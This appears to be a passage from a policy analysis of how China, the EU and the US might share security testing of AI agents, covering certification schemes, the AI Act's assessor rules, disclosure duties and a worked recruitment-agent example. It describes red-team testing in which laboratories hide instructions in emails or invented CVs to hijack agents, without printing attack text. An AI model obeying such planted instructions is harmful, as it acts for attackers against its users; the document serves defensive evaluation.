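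Companies have found a way around part of the problem. The testing company Applus+ Laboratories offers customers preliminary evaluations in Shanghai before its laboratories in Spain do the official ones, according to its *Shanghai IT laboratory receives ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation*. Spain can issue certificates, so a product from a non-member country can obtain one there. The preliminary evaluations save customers time, but the official decision is based on work done in Europe.

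Even members generally have to recognise each other's certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless they have agreed on a detailed specification for that type of product. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also warns buyers not to judge risk by the evaluation alone, but to consider the vendor's reputation and country of origin too. A Chinese agent with a valid certificate could therefore still lose a Canadian government contract.

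Applying Common Criteria to agents would be difficult because an evaluation covers a defined version of a product, and an agent's supplier may replace the model before a slow evaluation is finished. The scheme does have a useful measure called attack potential, which is the effort needed to exploit a weakness. It takes account of the attacker's expertise, resources and time. Two laboratories could use it to report how hard it was to hijack an agent, as well as how often they succeeded. But that effort can drop suddenly when somebody publishes an email that hijacks the agent.

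### Device labels and the AI Act's rule on foreign assessors

Countries have accepted each other's security labels for consumer devices more easily. Singapore and Finland agreed to recognise each other's labels in 2021, and Singapore reached a similar agreement with Germany in 2022. The schemes draw on ETSI's standard for connected devices, EN 303 645, which begins with plain requirements such as no universal default passwords. Two laboratories are unlikely to disagree about whether a device meets that requirement.

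For agents, the closest equivalents are a working shutdown button and a rule that blocks email to unknown addresses. A label for these controls would be easier to recognise abroad than one for resistance to prompt injection, although buyers might assume it covered prompt injection too.

China is developing its own device label, starting with home cameras. SESEC reports that the scheme has three levels (basic, enhanced and leading) and expects it to affect access to the Chinese market. The March 2026 draft of the scheme's test requirements was a TC260 practice guide. Even if China used the same tests as Singapore, the two governments would need an agreement on who may issue the labels.

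Article 39 of the AI Act allows a certification body outside the EU to do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. Without such an agreement, even a technically capable laboratory in Shanghai or Chicago could not issue certificates under the Act.

This rule matters less for agents whose providers can declare conformity themselves. For example, an agent that screens job applicants doesn't need a notified body, so its provider can include a foreign laboratory's results in its own technical documentation. Nobody has to recognise the laboratory beforehand, though European authorities may later find the evidence inadequate. The lack of a prior check also makes it easier for providers to use weak evidence.

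### Legal force, secrets and distrust

Mutual recognition is hard to arrange between a mandatory standard and voluntary guidance, because each side normally has to offer something the other can accept. A Chinese authority could study a private American test report, but the US government has no official AI agent certificate to offer in return.

Thorough testing also requires access that suppliers may not want to give. A laboratory can send emails to an agent through its normal interface, but it may need the model, the source code or the hidden instructions to find out why an attack worked. The AI Act lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system only when other checks are insufficient. If each of the three regions asked for its own copy, the code could be stolen from three more places.

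Another problem is who must be told when a test finds a weakness. China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities give makers of network products two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If a test in Shanghai found a serious flaw in an agent's mail tool, the Chinese government could learn about it while customers in Munich and Chicago were still waiting for a fix. It is less clear whether such rules cover a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection, which nobody can simply patch.

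Governments may not trust the testers either. In May 2025, the US communications regulator, the FCC, voted to stop recognising electronics-testing laboratories owned or controlled by foreign adversaries, including China. SESEC's agenda for March 2026 lists TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, as a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration, so a foreign supplier might worry about who sees its documents. Chinese suppliers could have the same worry about Common Criteria, because the Common Criteria Portal lists the American scheme as belonging to the Department of Defense and the Spanish one to the National Intelligence Centre.

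The 2026 dispute over distillation makes testing harder still, because a good security test and an attempt to copy a model both involve sending it thousands of questions and recording the answers. If a developer mistook a Chinese laboratory for a copier and followed the American agencies' advice to alter the model's answers, the laboratory would be testing an altered model, possibly without knowing it. The developer could prevent this by registering the laboratory in advance, but only if the two sides already trusted each other.

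### Common tests now or later

Common tests could save companies a lot of money. Suppose a full set of tests costs *C* in each of three regions, and a company can reuse a share *r* of the evidence from the first region in the other two. The total cost is *C* + 2(1 − *r*)*C*, which is 3*C* if none of the evidence is reusable and 1.6*C* if 70% is. Small suppliers, which might otherwise sell in only one region, would gain the most.

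Common tests could also cover gaps in regional standards. ETSI's standard does not specifically address forged messages between agents, but if a joint test included them, European suppliers would find out whether their agents accept such messages.

The main danger is that an early agreement would lock in a weak test. An international standard based on the older attacks in CAISI's experiment would have falsely reassured buyers in all three regions. International standards are slow to write, and probably slow to correct, because many countries have to agree. ITU-T does not expect to finish its evaluation methods until December 2027.

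Sharing the attacks themselves could also do harm. Laboratories need working examples, but the same examples would help criminals, and developers could train their models to pass them. Keeping the attacks secret avoids this, but then a foreign authority has to accept results from a test it cannot inspect.

The best compromise is probably to agree on the procedure and let each laboratory write new attacks. The procedure could specify the minimum number of tries, the time allowed for adapting attacks, and what counts as success. Results would be less comparable than with a fixed set of emails, but would go out of date more slowly. There is much less reason to wait on shutdown, logging and permissions, where tests stay valid longer.

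### One agent in Shanghai, Munich and Chicago

Suppose a firm has an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails interview invitations. It wants to sell the agent to employers in Shanghai, Munich and Chicago in early 2028. By then the AI Act's duties for recruitment systems should apply, and China should have finished its mandatory standard, though companies may get more time before it takes effect.

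The firm starts with one set of tests. Its staff list the agent's tools and permissions, check that it cannot email anyone except applicants, and hire a laboratory to hide instructions in invented CVs. If it used real CVs, the firm would also have to deal with each region's rules on personal data.

| Evidence | Shanghai | Munich | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the agent and its tools | Reuse, with local tools added | Reuse in the technical documentation | Reuse |
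| Tests of mail restrictions, logs and shutdown | Repeat on the local installation | Reuse if the version and settings match | Reuse if the version and settings match |
| Hidden instructions in CVs | Repeat with Chinese CVs, and fully if the model differs | Reuse, with German CVs added | Reuse if the buyer trusts the laboratory |
| Tests for forbidden content | Needed if the public uses the service | Not part of the security evidence | Only if the buyer asks |
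| Final statement | Whatever the mandatory standard requires, if it applies | EU declaration of conformity | Contract or private assessment |

Shanghai is likely to need the most new work. Some developers restrict access by region, so the firm may not be able to offer the same American model there. With another model, the earlier test results on hidden instructions would be of little use, even if the rest of the software stayed the same. The agent might also connect to a Chinese messaging service whose permissions nobody had tested in Munich or Chicago.

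The legal duties in Shanghai depend on who uses the agent. The planned standard focuses on products for the public, so it might not cover a tool sold only to employers. If the firm also let job seekers chat with the agent, it would probably have to test for the 31 content risks in GB/T 45654 and file the model with the authorities. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the May 2026 policy provides for mandatory standards, filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare. A hospital that bought the agent might therefore need more evidence than a shop would.

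In Munich, the firm can sign the declaration itself and support it with the laboratory's results from Chicago. It still has to relate each result to the AI Act's requirements, some of which, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, a hijacking test does not cover. A Chinese certificate might support the declaration but would not replace it.

The employer in Chicago can choose which assurance to accept. It might accept the documents from Munich or ask for a private assessment against AIUC-1. It might reject the results from Shanghai because of the laboratory's location, even if the tests there were harder.

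The firm could save money by keeping the original emails, the agent's responses and the exact settings as well as the pass rate. An assessor who counted success differently could then recalculate the result without rerunning the test. If the firm later changed the model in all three cities, it would have to repeat the hidden-instruction tests, but most of its evidence on the mail restrictions would remain usable.
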